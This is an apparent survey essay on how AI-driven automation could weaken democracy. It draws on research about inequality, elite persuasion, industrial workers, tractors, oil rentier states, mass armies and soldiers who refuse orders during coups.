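In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) warn that inequality and weak democracy could reinforce each other. If AI lowers the value of human labor, the rich will gain political influence, and corruption, populism and public discontent will grow. A weakened democracy will then be less able to tax and regulate, so inequality will rise further. Bell and Korinek think a sudden shock, such as AI replacing many workers at once, could greatly speed this up. The result could be far larger income gaps and much less political say for ordinary citizens.

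If Boix is right about re-equilibration, elections could interrupt this loop, but he adds that the shock must not be too large or abrupt. He also expects the remedies to become more contentious, because voters with no hope of a well-paid job might demand money instead of better schools.

The correction also depends on how easily the elite can use money to override votes. Acemoglu and Robinson published a model of this in 2008. Each member of the elite decides how much to spend on influence, such as lobbying, bribes or hired force. Democracy gives citizens an advantage, but in the basic version the elite spends just enough more to cancel it. Economic policy then favors the elite equally often with or without democracy. The model is about landlords who want cheap labor, but owners who want low taxes would face a similar choice.

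The elite wins more often when it has fewer members and more at stake. Each member of a small group gets a larger share of the benefit, and so has a stronger reason to pay for influence. This is worrying if a few companies own most advanced AI. But if democratic rules limit how much influence money can buy, policy favors the citizens more often under democracy. This supports Bell and Korinek's proposals to fund campaigns publicly and to restrict movement between government and the industries it regulates.

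Bell and Korinek also want governments to steer AI toward helping workers instead of replacing them, strengthen unions, and stop taxing employment more heavily than machines. These measures could slow the loop while companies still need employees, but would do little under full automation. In that case, Bell and Korinek think governments may need other ways to distribute income, and should not require people to work for it. Whoever controlled the government could stop these payments, even after promising to continue them, so people who lived on them would need the vote to protect their income.

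### Cheap persuasion with one elite or two

AI could also help elites change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky 2025) models a government that chooses between two policies each year and needs majority support for its choice. The government can shift public opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. It also does not know which policy it will prefer next year.

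A single elite in this position has a reason to keep the public divided. If the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the change in opinion, raising support for a policy from 20% to 50% costs 36 times as much as raising it from 45% to 50%. An even split lets the elite switch policies cheaply, so whenever it changes opinion, it moves opinion toward 50%. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, opinion gets there faster.

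If two elites with opposite aims take turns in office, an even split in public opinion is dangerous for the one in power, because its rival can easily win a majority next year. It may do better to build a majority so large that overturning it would cost the rival more than the rival would gain. If getting its way is worth *H* to each side, and shifting a fraction *x* of the public costs *kx*², the rival will not pay to shift more than √(*H*/*k*). If *H* is 1 and *k* is 16, the rival will shift at most a quarter of the public, so 75% support is safe. If persuasion becomes four times cheaper, only unanimous support is safe, and if it becomes cheaper still, no majority is. In Kunievsky's simulations, rival elites can produce broad agreement when persuasion is expensive, but they too drive the public toward an even split once persuasion is cheap.

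These results depend on the strong assumptions that only the group in office can persuade people, that voters never learn from experience that a policy is bad, and that elections always take place. Polarization here means only that opinion is evenly divided, which need not involve hostility. Even with these limits, the difference between one elite and two matters, because a losing elite can hope to win people back when it is next in office. If there is only one elite, elections can continue for decades without changing who governs.

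Cheap persuasion could also reduce an elite's need for force. In the earlier example, a tax of 78% would serve voters best. If the elite convinced them to accept 25%, it would lose only 22% of its income under democracy, and repression would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that. A country could therefore keep its elections while its voters lost most of the benefit from them.

### When AI owners would want limits on government

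In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that people with new fortunes often have more to fear from the state than from poor voters, because a ruler can use an army to seize a factory. Industrialization created wealthy groups outside the old ruling class, and they demanded a say in government to protect their property. In this theory, rising income inequality can favor democracy if it reflects the growth of such groups. Concentrated land ownership hinders democracy because it strengthens the old elite.

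The Reform Act fits this account well. Most of the people who gained the vote owned or rented valuable property, and many lived in cities that had never had a member of Parliament. Organizations such as the Birmingham Political Union had campaigned for reform. That may also be why petitions influenced Parliament more than rural riots did.

AI owners might want similar protection if they were outside the government and feared it would seize their property. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the authorities arrested him in 2003, and a state company later acquired most of his oil business. AI owners would have more reason to want independent courts if there were several owners and each feared that a rival might capture the state. They would have less reason if they already controlled officials, or if the government was their main customer and treated them well.

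The two theories disagree about owners who cannot move their wealth. For Boix, immobile wealth makes owners fear voters and so favors dictatorship. By Ansell and Samuels's reasoning, it should also make them fear the dictator. Suppose the owners see a one-in-four chance that a dictator will take everything, an expected loss of 25%. The elite in the example loses about that much to voters when it has 40% of national income, so it might reasonably choose either regime. When it has 80%, it would lose 72% under democracy and would do better under the dictator, even with the risk. Automation could thus create new fortunes and still make their owners less willing to accept majority rule, unless voters settled for much lower taxes.

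Owners can also get protection from the state without giving everyone the vote. After Parliament removed James II in 1688, it took control of taxation and public borrowing. Acemoglu and Robinson, following Douglass North and Barry Weingast, explain that people could then lend to the Crown with more confidence because Parliament held much of the debt and would make sure the Crown repaid it. Parliament thus limited the government well over two centuries before most British adults could vote. AI owners might likewise want strong courts and secure property in a pluralist order that gave other people very little.

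AI owners might also be unable to get what they wanted. The reformers of 1832 had crowds on their side. That May, when the king tried to form a government opposed to reform, protests broke out in the industrial cities, some with the support of middle-class organizations, and the king backed down. Crowds would be less useful against a government with automated police. The owners would have to rely on the government's need for their technology, and would lose that leverage if officials learned to run the systems themselves.

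In an established democracy, courts and an elected legislature already limit what the government can take from owners. To get rid of elections, owners would have to help someone gain enough power to ignore those limits, and that person could then turn on them.

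## Statistics on workers, landowners, machines and income

Rich countries are much more likely than poor ones to be democracies. According to Boix's *Democracy, Development and the International System*, 94% of countries with an income above $10,000 per person held free elections in 1999, but only 18% of those below $2,000 did. Countries have usually grown rich by moving people from farms into factories and offices, and the new jobs may have done more than the income to make them democratic. AI could make countries much richer without creating such jobs, so the extra income might not lead more of them to become democracies.

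### Does growth make countries democratic?

In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi pointed out that this pattern could arise even if growth doesn't turn dictatorships into democracies. Countries might become democracies at any level of income, for many reasons, but stay democratic only if they are rich.

Let *d* be the chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy in a given year, and *b* the chance that a democracy breaks down. In the long run, the share of countries that are democracies settles at

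*d*/(*d* + *b*).

Suppose *d* is 2% at every level of income. If *b* is 12.5% in poor countries, about 14% of them will be democracies at any time. If *b* is 0.2% in rich countries, about 91% of them will be. This is close to the real pattern in 1999, even though wealth in this example doesn't make dictatorships more likely to become democracies.

Przeworski and Limongi studied 135 countries from 1950 to 1990 and concluded that wealth mainly preserves democracy. A democracy with an income below $1,000 per person (in 1985 dollars) had a one-in-eight chance of breaking down each year. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, where income per person was $6,055 just before the 1976 coup. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level, and none broke down. Dictatorships did not become clearly more likely to democratize as they got richer.

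Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, objected that these data start too late. Most rich countries were already democracies by 1950, so few rich dictatorships were left to observe. Using data from the mid-nineteenth century onward, they found that growth had made dictatorships more likely to democratize, especially before 1950. They open with Chile and Benin, both dictatorships in 1985, when Chile's income was three times Benin's. Chile freely elected a president in 1989 and Benin did so in 1991, so this pair can't settle the argument.

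Rich and poor countries also differ in more than income. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but how Europeans colonized the two places might explain both differences. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Robinson, Simon Johnson and Pierre Yared, 2008) addresses this problem by comparing each country with itself at different times, a method called country fixed effects. Without fixed effects, doubling a country's income was associated with a rise of about 0.05 five years later on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. With fixed effects, the rise was less than 0.01, which could easily be due to chance. The paper suggests that some societies set out centuries ago on paths that led to both wealth and democracy, and others on paths that led to neither.

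Fixed effects can miss a cause that works slowly. South Korea's economy grew quickly for about 25 years before its dictatorship ended. The result also depends on the data and the model. Boix used fixed effects with data from 1900 to 2017 and did find a link between income and democracy. *Income and the Eventual Rise of Democracy* (Debowicz, 2025) suggests that such disagreements may arise because rising income reduces political liberties in poor countries and expands them in rich ones, so a model that assumes a single effect for all countries shows no link.

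The speed of growth may matter as well as the level of income. In a study mainly about landowners, Albertus found that when economies were growing quickly, dictatorships were less likely to become democracies and democracies were more likely to survive. Fast growth seems to help whatever regime is already in place. If that is still true with AI, rapid growth would help to stabilize democracy in Denmark and dictatorship in China.

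### Breakdowns above $10,000

Boix argued in 2021 that wealth strongly protects democracy. Of the 69 breakdowns of democracy between 1800 and 2007, half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, a third were in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none were in countries above $10,000.

Hungary now looks like a counterexample. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010, but *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as an electoral autocracy from 2018, meaning that several parties compete but elections are not free and fair enough for a democracy. The report comes from V-Dem, a project based in Sweden that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions. Hungary's income in 2018 was about $25,000 per person in 2011 dollars, according to the Maddison Project's estimates. Boix's threshold would be roughly $14,000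 in the same dollars, assuming it is in 1996 prices like the other incomes in that passage.

V-Dem also records breakdowns in Serbia in 2014 and Mexico in 2024, though it considers Mexico a borderline case. Both countries were much closer to the threshold than Hungary was.

Whether Hungary counts depends on the definition of a breakdown. Orbán's government restricted the press and interfered with elections, but opposition parties could still campaign and win seats. V-Dem published its classification in March 2026, a month before a parliamentary election. If the test of democracy is whether incumbents can lose, election results are better evidence than an expert rating. Boix replies to warnings about democratic decline by citing Andrew Little and Anne Meng, who found little sign of a worldwide decline in more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose.

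Even so, $10,000 no longer looks like a safe level. Many of the breakdowns Boix counted were sudden, such as Chile's coup in 1973, and wealth may protect better against coups than against elected leaders who gradually weaken their opponents. Of the 28 countries that Nord and colleagues list as democracies when their current decline began, 15 have already become autocracies. Much richer countries have also declined, though without breaking down. Nord and colleagues downgraded the United States from a liberal to an electoral democracy in 2025, mainly because Congress and the courts did less to restrain the president, but they found its elections largely unaffected.

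Inequality may help explain why wealth alone does not protect democracy. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) found that inequality was one of the strongest predictors of where democracy erodes, and that even wealthy, long-established democracies are vulnerable if they are very unequal. This seems to conflict with the finding, which Boix relies on, that a high level of development cancels the damage from inequality. Both could be right if wealth keeps democracies from collapsing but not from declining in quality.

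### Factory workers and the power to disrupt

Income per person also doesn't show where the money comes from. The political scientist Sam van Noort objects that most research treats an extra 1% of income from large estates, mines or tourism as if it had the same political effect as an extra 1% from manufacturing. His *Industrialization and Democracy* (2021) instead uses data on manufacturing jobs in 145 countries from 1845 to 2015. The highly developed countries of the West and East Asia all became democracies when about 25% of their workers were in manufacturing. Almost no other country has reached that level without eventually becoming a well-functioning democracy.

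Van Noort's explanation is that factories make mass protest easier to organize and harder to suppress. The link held after allowing for income, inequality, lasting differences between countries and worldwide trends. It applied to both the arrival and the survival of democracy.

The word "eventually" makes the 25% rule hard to refute. Communist Czechoslovakia and East Germany had large manufacturing workforces for four decades before they democratized. In Singapore, manufacturing employed about 30% of workers in 1980, and V-Dem still classifies the country as an autocracy. The rule also gives little reason to expect democracy in countries that are industrializing now. Rodrik estimates that manufacturing's share of jobs has typically peaked at about 19% since 1990, so most of these countries would never reach 25%, even without AI.

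If factory workers have unusual power, their protests should succeed more often than other people's. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, tested this by recording which social group dominated each major opposition movement worldwide between 1900 and 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers than other movements or no organized movement. The evidence for urban middle-class movements was mixed, and peasant movements rarely led to democracy. The advantage of urban groups was greater in more urban societies and in recent decades.

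These comparisons cannot show how much of the success was due to the workers. Workers may be more willing to join a movement when the regime already looks weak, so their presence may partly reflect that the dictator was about to fall. Assigning each movement to one dominant group also hides alliances, which may be why some movements were effective.

Winning democracy also doesn't guarantee keeping it. In an article republished by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the three researchers contrasted Tunisia, where unions were part of the coalition that secured a peaceful transition after 2011, with Egypt, where the movement drew mainly on middle-class professionals and dictatorship returned. But in 2021 Tunisia's president suspended parliament and began to rule by decree. V-Dem now classifies both countries as electoral autocracies.

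In a 2018 article, which he summarized on the Marxist Sociology Blog, the sociologist Adaner Usmani tried to measure workers' power more directly. He used the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction or transport, where unions have historically been strongest. Across dozens of countries and much of the modern period, democracy advanced as this share grew. A strong landlord class was among the main obstacles to democracy. Usmani argues that the poor gained influence because the rich came to depend on routines the poor could interrupt, not because the poor grew wealthier or might suddenly rebel.

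But Usmani's measure counts jobs, not strikes. It gives a country with free unions the same score as one that jails union leaders if both have the same mix of jobs. It also counts a thousand dockworkers the same as a thousand people sewing shirts, although the dockworkers could stop a country's trade.

Workers who can stop an economy might not use that power for democracy. The political scientist Eva Bellin argues in *Contingent Democrats* that labor's support for democracy varies in late-developing countries, and that workers who depend on the state or enjoy unusual privileges have less reason to want it. Under partial automation, a government could afford high pay for the few specialists it still needed, who might then have little in common with everyone else.

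### Landowners before and after the 1970s

Albertus ran the first worldwide statistical test of whether labor-dependent farming harms democracy. He measured labor dependence by taking the number of families working in agriculture, subtracting the number of farms that families owned or held securely, and dividing the result by the number of families in the country. If 50 out of 100 families farm and 20 of those 50 have their own land, the figure is 30%. It ranges from 0.1% in the United States in the early 2000s to 73% in Iraq in the early 1950s.

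Albertus then compared this figure with changes of regime from 1930 to the early 2000s. In the simplest comparison, an increase of about 31 percentage points made a democracy an estimated 24% more likely to break down. The link remained after he allowed for income, growth, oil, urbanization and several other differences. Countries with more of this farming also had fewer eligible voters and less fair elections.

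But the harm seems to have ended in the 1970s. Before 1974, labor-dependent farming made democracies more likely to break down. After 1974, it had no detectable effect on breakdown, and dictatorships with more of it were somewhat more likely to become democracies. The results were similar with other dividing years between 1968 and 1980. Albertus concludes that such farming went from hurting democracy to helping it, but the evidence that it helped is weaker than the evidence that it stopped doing harm, because chance could plausibly explain the link with new democracies.

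He tested three reasons why landowners might have changed their minds:

- **Open financial markets.** Landowners could sell to foreigners and move their money abroad, so they had less to fear from voters.
- **Land reform nearby.** Governments in Cuba, Peru and Vietnam took land from large owners in the 1960s and early 1970s. Such seizures were more common under dictators, whom courts and parliaments did less to restrain.
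- **Civil war.** Rural rebellions made repression expensive, and compromise began to look cheaper.

The data gave more support to explanations based on land reform and civil war than to one based on financial openness, which made no detectable difference. This counts against the theory that the rich will tolerate democracy if they can move their wealth, at least for landowners. Fear of a dictator or a long war seems to have mattered more to them than being able to move their wealth.

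Landowners who accepted democracy also benefited from it. Albertus found that countries with more labor-dependent farming tended to keep constitutions written under dictatorship, protect property strongly and give local voters fewer ways to challenge landowners. AI owners who feared a ruler might also accept democracy in return for similar protections.

Owners in a fully automated economy would have less to fear from rebellion, because rebels could damage their property but could not deprive them of labor. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood, whom Albertus cites, argues that long insurgencies in El Salvador and South Africa persuaded the rich to compromise partly because they depended economically on the rebels. A plantation owner, for example, cannot harvest crops while the workers are rebelling.

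Albertus's measure counts families without land, which is not quite the same as landlords' power. Tenant farmers in late nineteenth-century Britain often had long leases, but the measure would count them as dependent. The data also begin in 1930, so they cannot test Moore's account of how the first democracies arose.

### What tractors did

In *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?*, the political scientists David Samuels and Henry Thomson link farm mechanization to landowners giving up their support for autocracy. A landowner with tractors needs fewer workers, and so has less reason to want a government that keeps them poor, stops them from organizing and controls how they vote. Mechanization also leaves fewer people in the countryside to demand a share of the land.

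Landowners often buy tractors after their workers have left, so it is hard to show that the machines caused the change. When factories in nearby cities offer better pay, farm wages rise and machines become a better investment. The same factories may also lead to unions and a larger middle class, so a statistical link between tractors and democracy could partly reflect these changes in the cities. If Albertus is right that labor-dependent farming stopped endangering democracy in the 1970s, replacing farm workers should have done less for democracy after that.

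Cotton farming in the American South is an example of the combined effect of machines and city jobs. Machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999), by the economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie, argues that planters kept workers loyal by offering housing, credit and protection, and that southern members of Congress blocked welfare programs that would have made those workers less dependent. Once planters had machines, they had less reason to oppose such programs, and some were glad to see their former workers leave.

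But planters did not hand over political power. Most southern members of Congress opposed the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and the federal government had to enforce it. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from about 7% in 1964 to about 60% in 1967.

Part of the pressure for that law came from Black southerners who had already left the region. About six million moved to the North and West between 1910 and 1970. Many found factory jobs in cities such as Detroit and Chicago, where they could join unions and vote, which gave northern politicians a reason to support civil rights. The United Auto Workers helped pay for the 1963 March on Washington. Machines weakened the planters' motive for repression, but much of the pressure for change came from the jobs and votes that Black southerners gained outside the South.

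Spain went through a similar change under a dictatorship. In the 1930s, conflict between landowners and farm laborers had helped destroy the Spanish Republic. The number of tractors grew roughly sixfold between 1960 and 1975, and agriculture's share of jobs fell from about 40% to a little over 20%. Many who left the land went to work in Madrid, Barcelona and the Basque Country, and others went to France, Germany or Switzerland. When Francisco Franco died in 1975, landowners had far fewer landless laborers to fear, and there were many more industrial workers who could strike. Large strikes in 1976 pressured the government, and Spain held free elections in June 1977.

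Pakistan adopted tractors without having enough factories to employ the farm workers they displaced. In a 1975 study for the World Bank, John McInerney and Graham Donaldson found that farms that bought tractors more than doubled in average size, partly because their owners evicted tenants, and that each tractor eliminated about five full-time jobs. The army overthrew the elected government in 1977, for reasons that had little to do with farming. One country proves little, but Pakistan's experience suggests that machines can make landowners less dependent on workers without giving those workers any new power.

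### When people have no new jobs to go to

Tractors and factory jobs could both help democracy, tractors by reducing landowners' reasons to resist it and factory jobs by giving workers more power to demand it. Farm laborers had been indispensable too, but they were scattered across the countryside, often lived in the landowner's housing and could lose both home and job if they protested. Those who left for factories could organize more easily and were harder for one employer to punish.

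In a hypothetical country with 100 workers, 60 are farm laborers, 10 work in factories and 30 do other jobs. Tractors replace 40 of the laborers. If half of those 40 find factory jobs, manufacturing grows to 30% of the original workforce, which is above van Noort's 25%. If none do, it stays at 10%, and 40 people can neither strike nor earn a living. The landowners need 20 laborers in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what happens in the cities.

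| Situation | Owners' need to control workers | Workers' power to stop production |
|---|---|---|
| Farming before tractors | High | Low |
| Tractors and new factory jobs | Low | High |
| Tractors and no new jobs | Low | Low |
| Full automation | None | None |

The tractor evidence is therefore only partly encouraging about AI. Owners with no workers would have one less reason to oppose democracy, though they might still fear taxes. But the people whom machines replaced would lose their strongest means of applying pressure, and unlike the farm laborers of Mississippi or Andalusia, they could not regain it by moving to a city.

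People without jobs could still protest, and most of them would already live in cities. The closest comparison is with middle-class movements, since professionals and students usually cannot stop an economy as quickly as miners or railway workers can. Dahlum and colleagues found that these movements sometimes led to democracy, but less reliably than those of industrial workers. Protests by people without jobs may succeed even less often, because many professionals in past movements did work that their governments needed.

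People in existing democracies would also keep their votes, and some evidence suggests that votes can protect a democracy after factory jobs have gone. In the United States, manufacturing employed about a quarter of workers in the 1950s and now employs less than a tenth. In Britain, the share fell from about a third in the 1970s to roughly a tenth. Both countries have kept holding competitive elections, although their manufacturing shares are now far below the level at which the countries in van Noort's study became democratic.

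In those countries, however, most people who would once have worked in factories found jobs in shops, hospitals, offices and schools, and governments still needed their labor and taxes. Even with this milder change, confidence in politicians fell. Boix reports that almost 80% of Americans in the late 1950s thought politicians cared about their opinions, compared with about 20% today. The decline had many other causes, but it shows that elections can remain stable while many people believe voting achieves little.

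Higher income might make up for some of the lost bargaining power, since a richer country can afford generous payments to people without jobs. How much higher income would protect democracy depends on why rich democracies have survived. If they survived because wealthy people mind taxes less when they have plenty left, AI could strengthen democracy. But if they survived because they had large, organized workforces, an automated economy could become as rich as Switzerland and still lack the workforce that kept Swiss democracy stable.

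## Rulers who needed few workers or soldiers

Before oil, Kuwait's ruler had to consult the merchants, who owned the pearling fleet and the trading ships and whose taxes paid for much of his government. In 1938 the leading families elected a council that tried to take control of his finances. He dissolved it within months, but he still needed the merchants' money until oil exports began in 1946. The political scientist Jill Crystal argues that the merchants then accepted a smaller role in politics in return for a share of the oil wealth.

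AI could put most people in the merchants' position. No ruler has ruled without any workers or soldiers, but some have needed very little from their own citizens. Their countries are the closest thing to a test of how AI might affect political regimes.

### Oil and the rentier state

A rentier state lives on income from a resource such as oil and needs little tax from its people. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) also gives Hazem Beblawi's stricter definition, in which the money comes from foreigners, it goes directly to the state, and only a few people help to produce it.

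A government with such an income can keep taxes low, hire its supporters and pay for a large police force. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, wages and benefits. Low taxes may also make people less likely to monitor their government. Ross describes a field experiment that Laura Paler ran in the Indonesian district of Blora. People monitored officials more after a treatment that emphasized taxes, but not after one that emphasized windfall income.

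Ross examined 114 countries that were dictatorships in 1960, or at independence if that came later. Those with more oil income per person had since spent less time as democracies, and none with a high oil income had successfully become a democracy. Other minerals do not seem to have this effect. Some studies find that oil made existing democracies more stable, others find no effect, and Ross's own work suggests that it can endanger poorer ones.

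In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that they do not. Because oil countries may differ from others in unmeasured ways, Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data that went back as far as 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and in many of the tests they became more democratic.

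Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Most of those two centuries contain almost no information about oil, because no country produced $100 worth per person before 1918. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at nearly the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 worth per person count as oil states.

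They attribute this to foreign companies, which took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. If so, oil did little to protect dictators until the money reached them. But the timing may have another explanation. Dictatorships of all kinds began to fall more often in the mid-1970s. Before then, when fewer fell, it would have been hard to detect anything that helped some of them survive.

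Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, accept that oil matters but think the curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin America's oil producers have become democracies since the early 1980s, and Mexico and Indonesia did so after decades of authoritarian rule. Smith and Waldner also argue that the small Gulf states bias the statistics. Without British protection, larger neighbors might have absorbed states such as Kuwait and Qatar, leaving fewer rich oil monarchies in the data. When they correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse.

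### Norway, the Gulf and Latin America

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, more than half a century after all its adults had gained the vote. Voters, parties and courts already controlled the government, so they also controlled the oil revenue. The state put most of it into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 per resident, and normally spends only the fund's expected return.

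Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can handle enormous public wealth, but weaker evidence that it can do so without depending on its people's work and taxes. Most Norwegian adults work, and the country's oil fund pays for only about a quarter of the government's budget. Taxes pay for most of the rest.

In the Gulf, ruling families were already in charge when the oil money came. They gave citizens free health care, public jobs and cheap electricity, but little control over the government. This shows that people can live well even when their rulers don't need them as workers or soldiers. But whether they do depends on the ruler. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after it found oil in the 1990s, but its president, who seized power in 1979, has left much of the population poor.

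The Gulf states do need workers, but most of their workers are foreigners. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen. Migrants construct the buildings and staff the hospitals, but they cannot vote, and the governments have little to fear from strikes because they can deport strikers. Like Prussia's serfs, these migrants are indispensable as a group but have few rights.

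Kuwait's rulers eventually shared some power. When the country became independent in 1961, Iraq claimed it, and the emir needed to show that Kuwaitis supported him. He held elections that year, and an elected parliament opened in 1963. The parliament often obstructed the government, but emirs could suspend it, and in 2024 the emir did so for up to four years. The threat from Iraq gave Kuwaitis some political influence even though the state did not need their taxes.

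Dunning's *Crude Democracy* offers a theory of why oil has had different effects on democracy. Oil money makes control of the government more valuable, which gives the rich a reason to support a coup. But it also lets an elected government pay for schools and pensions without taxing the rich as heavily, which gives them less reason to support one. Whether oil helps democracy depends on which effect is stronger.

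Suppose that without oil, voters would take an amount *T* from the rich. Let *R* be the government's oil income, and assume that each dollar of it replaces a dollar of tax. If coup leaders can keep a share *s* of the oil money for themselves, the rich gain from a coup

max(*T* − *R*, 0) + *sR*.

With *s* at one half, the results are:

| | No oil | Oil income of 20 | Oil income of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
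| Unequal country (*T* = 40) | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| More equal country (*T* = 5) | 5 | 10 | 50 |

A moderate oil income makes a coup less attractive in the unequal country and more attractive in the equal one. A very large oil income makes a coup attractive in both.

Dunning uses this reasoning to explain Latin America, where private wealth is very unequal and oil and other natural resources have been associated with democracy. Venezuela remained a democracy through the 1960s and 1970s, while militaries seized power in many neighboring countries. As its oil revenue fell in the 1980s and 1990s, its democracy became less stable.

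But high oil prices in the 2000s did not restore it. Hugo Chávez, who had led a failed coup in 1992 and won the presidency in 1998, used the oil money to strengthen his control. When prices collapsed in 2014, oil income made up about the same share of the economy in Venezuela as in Ecuador. Venezuela's government became more repressive and outlasted the collapse, while Ecuador's ruling party split and an opposition candidate won the presidency in 2021. World Peace Foundation (2024) attributes the difference to the unity of the ruling party and the reach of the armed forces. A government that has used its wealth to build a loyal army may therefore survive losing that wealth.

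The formula also suggests how who owns AI could matter. If private companies kept all the income from an automated economy, *T* would be very large, because voters would have nobody else to tax. If the government received it all, *R* would be very large, and whoever controlled the government would control nearly everything. In the unequal country, the rich gain least from a coup when *R* is 40, just enough to replace the taxes on them. That is an argument for a public fund that owns part, but not all, of the AI industry.

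### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could do to every country what oil did to rentier states. Governments pay for schools partly because educated people produce more and pay more tax. Companies offer parental leave because good employees could go elsewhere. If AI did the work instead, governments and companies would have less reason to spend money on people. This could happen even if no one wished anyone harm, because leaders who kept investing in people they did not need could lose out to rivals who stopped.

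The law professor Stephen Holmes makes a similar comparison in *The AI curse*. He expects that if most people live on payments from wealth they neither own nor govern, they will continue to consume, but their citizenship will lose its substance. Their rights would become favors that the powerful could withdraw.

The comparison with oil fails in several ways, some of them reassuring:

- Oil income goes mainly to governments, while most AI income so far goes to private companies. That may lead to a different problem. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that the industry's huge investment in fixed assets has increased its interest in controlling its regulators.
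- An oil field stays valuable without much innovation, but an AI company can lose its lead within months if a rival releases a better or cheaper model.
- Citizens cannot do much with a barrel of crude oil. They can use AI to start a business, organize a campaign or check a government's accounts.
- Most oil states were colonies or dictatorships when the money arrived. Many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which already had competitive elections and independent courts.
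- Rentier states sell their oil to countries where people work for a living. If AI replaced workers everywhere, there would be no such countries left to sell to.
- Oil replaces taxes but not labor. Saudi Arabia still needs nurses, teachers and police officers, whereas full automation would replace them too.

The last two differences make AI more worrying than oil. Competition between AI companies may not help much, because it can lower their profits without making them need employees.

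No large democracy is close to becoming a rentier state yet. In 2024 the American federal government got more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects this to change if AI displaces many workers, because income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help. The government would then have to make a deal with the AI companies to tax them instead, which would give the companies influence over how it spent the money. Unlike the oil monarchies, the government would depend on private companies that could bargain with it.

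### Mass armies and the vote

Governments have also needed people to fight. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studies thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and finds that their armies grew mainly because railways could carry and supply far more soldiers than roads could. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with creating the mass army, made little difference to the size of armies. In the late twentieth century, missiles and other precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful, so armies shrank.

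Von Knebel reviews the argument that mass armies helped to spread the vote. Rulers found it easier to recruit large numbers of men by giving them political rights, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argue that the vote made rulers' promises to reward soldiers credible, much as it makes promises to rebellious citizens credible in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Rulers also needed taxes to fight wars, which gave taxpayers a similar claim to political rights.

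Some politicians explicitly linked the vote to military service. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote" after the government expanded conscription in 1901, and parliament agreed to votes for nearly all men before the decade ended. In 1917, to win support for conscription, Canada's government gave the vote to soldiers' wives, mothers and sisters and took it away from many citizens born in enemy countries.

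But conscription did not always bring political rights. Prussia made military service universal in 1814 and kept its weighted voting system until 1918. The Soviet Union drafted tens of millions of people during the Second World War without holding free elections. Black Americans fought in both world wars, and many came home to states that would not let them vote. France gave all men the vote in 1848, decades before it had universal military service.

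The effect of mass armies is especially hard to isolate in the First World War because the war also brought down monarchies, strengthened unions and made governments fear revolution. Britain's 1918 reform gave the vote to nearly all men, but only to women over 30 who met a property test. That excluded many of the young women who had worked in munitions factories, so service to the war effort cannot fully explain who gained the vote. Mass armies seem to have strengthened the case for reform where people were already demanding it, without being necessary or sufficient for reform.

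The end of conscription is more relevant to AI. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. Supporters argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The government ended the draft two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Most of Western Europe also gave up conscription after the Cold War without restricting voting rights.

These examples suggest that rights can outlast the need that helped create them. But they cover only a few decades, and the governments involved still needed workers, taxpayers and volunteer soldiers. The need for soldiers has not disappeared either. Ukraine built more than a million drones in 2024, yet it had to lower its draft age that year because it was short of troops.

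### Soldiers and officials who refuse orders

Soldiers also have power over their own government because they can refuse to attack its opponents. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many moved slowly and avoided using force. Enough legislators got into the building to vote against the decree, 190 to 0, within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders only passively.

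Officials can do the same. When Wolfgang Kapp and a group of army officers seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored their orders and the central bank refused to give them money. Workers also held a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI ran the ministries and the bank, few officials would be left to refuse.

The fewer people a ruler needs for a crackdown, the more likely it is that all of them will obey. If it needs 20 commanders and each is 95% likely to obey, the chance that they all do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If it needs only three people, the chance is about 86%. These figures assume that each person decides independently. In practice, one refusal can encourage others, which makes it even more useful for a ruler to have fewer people to persuade.

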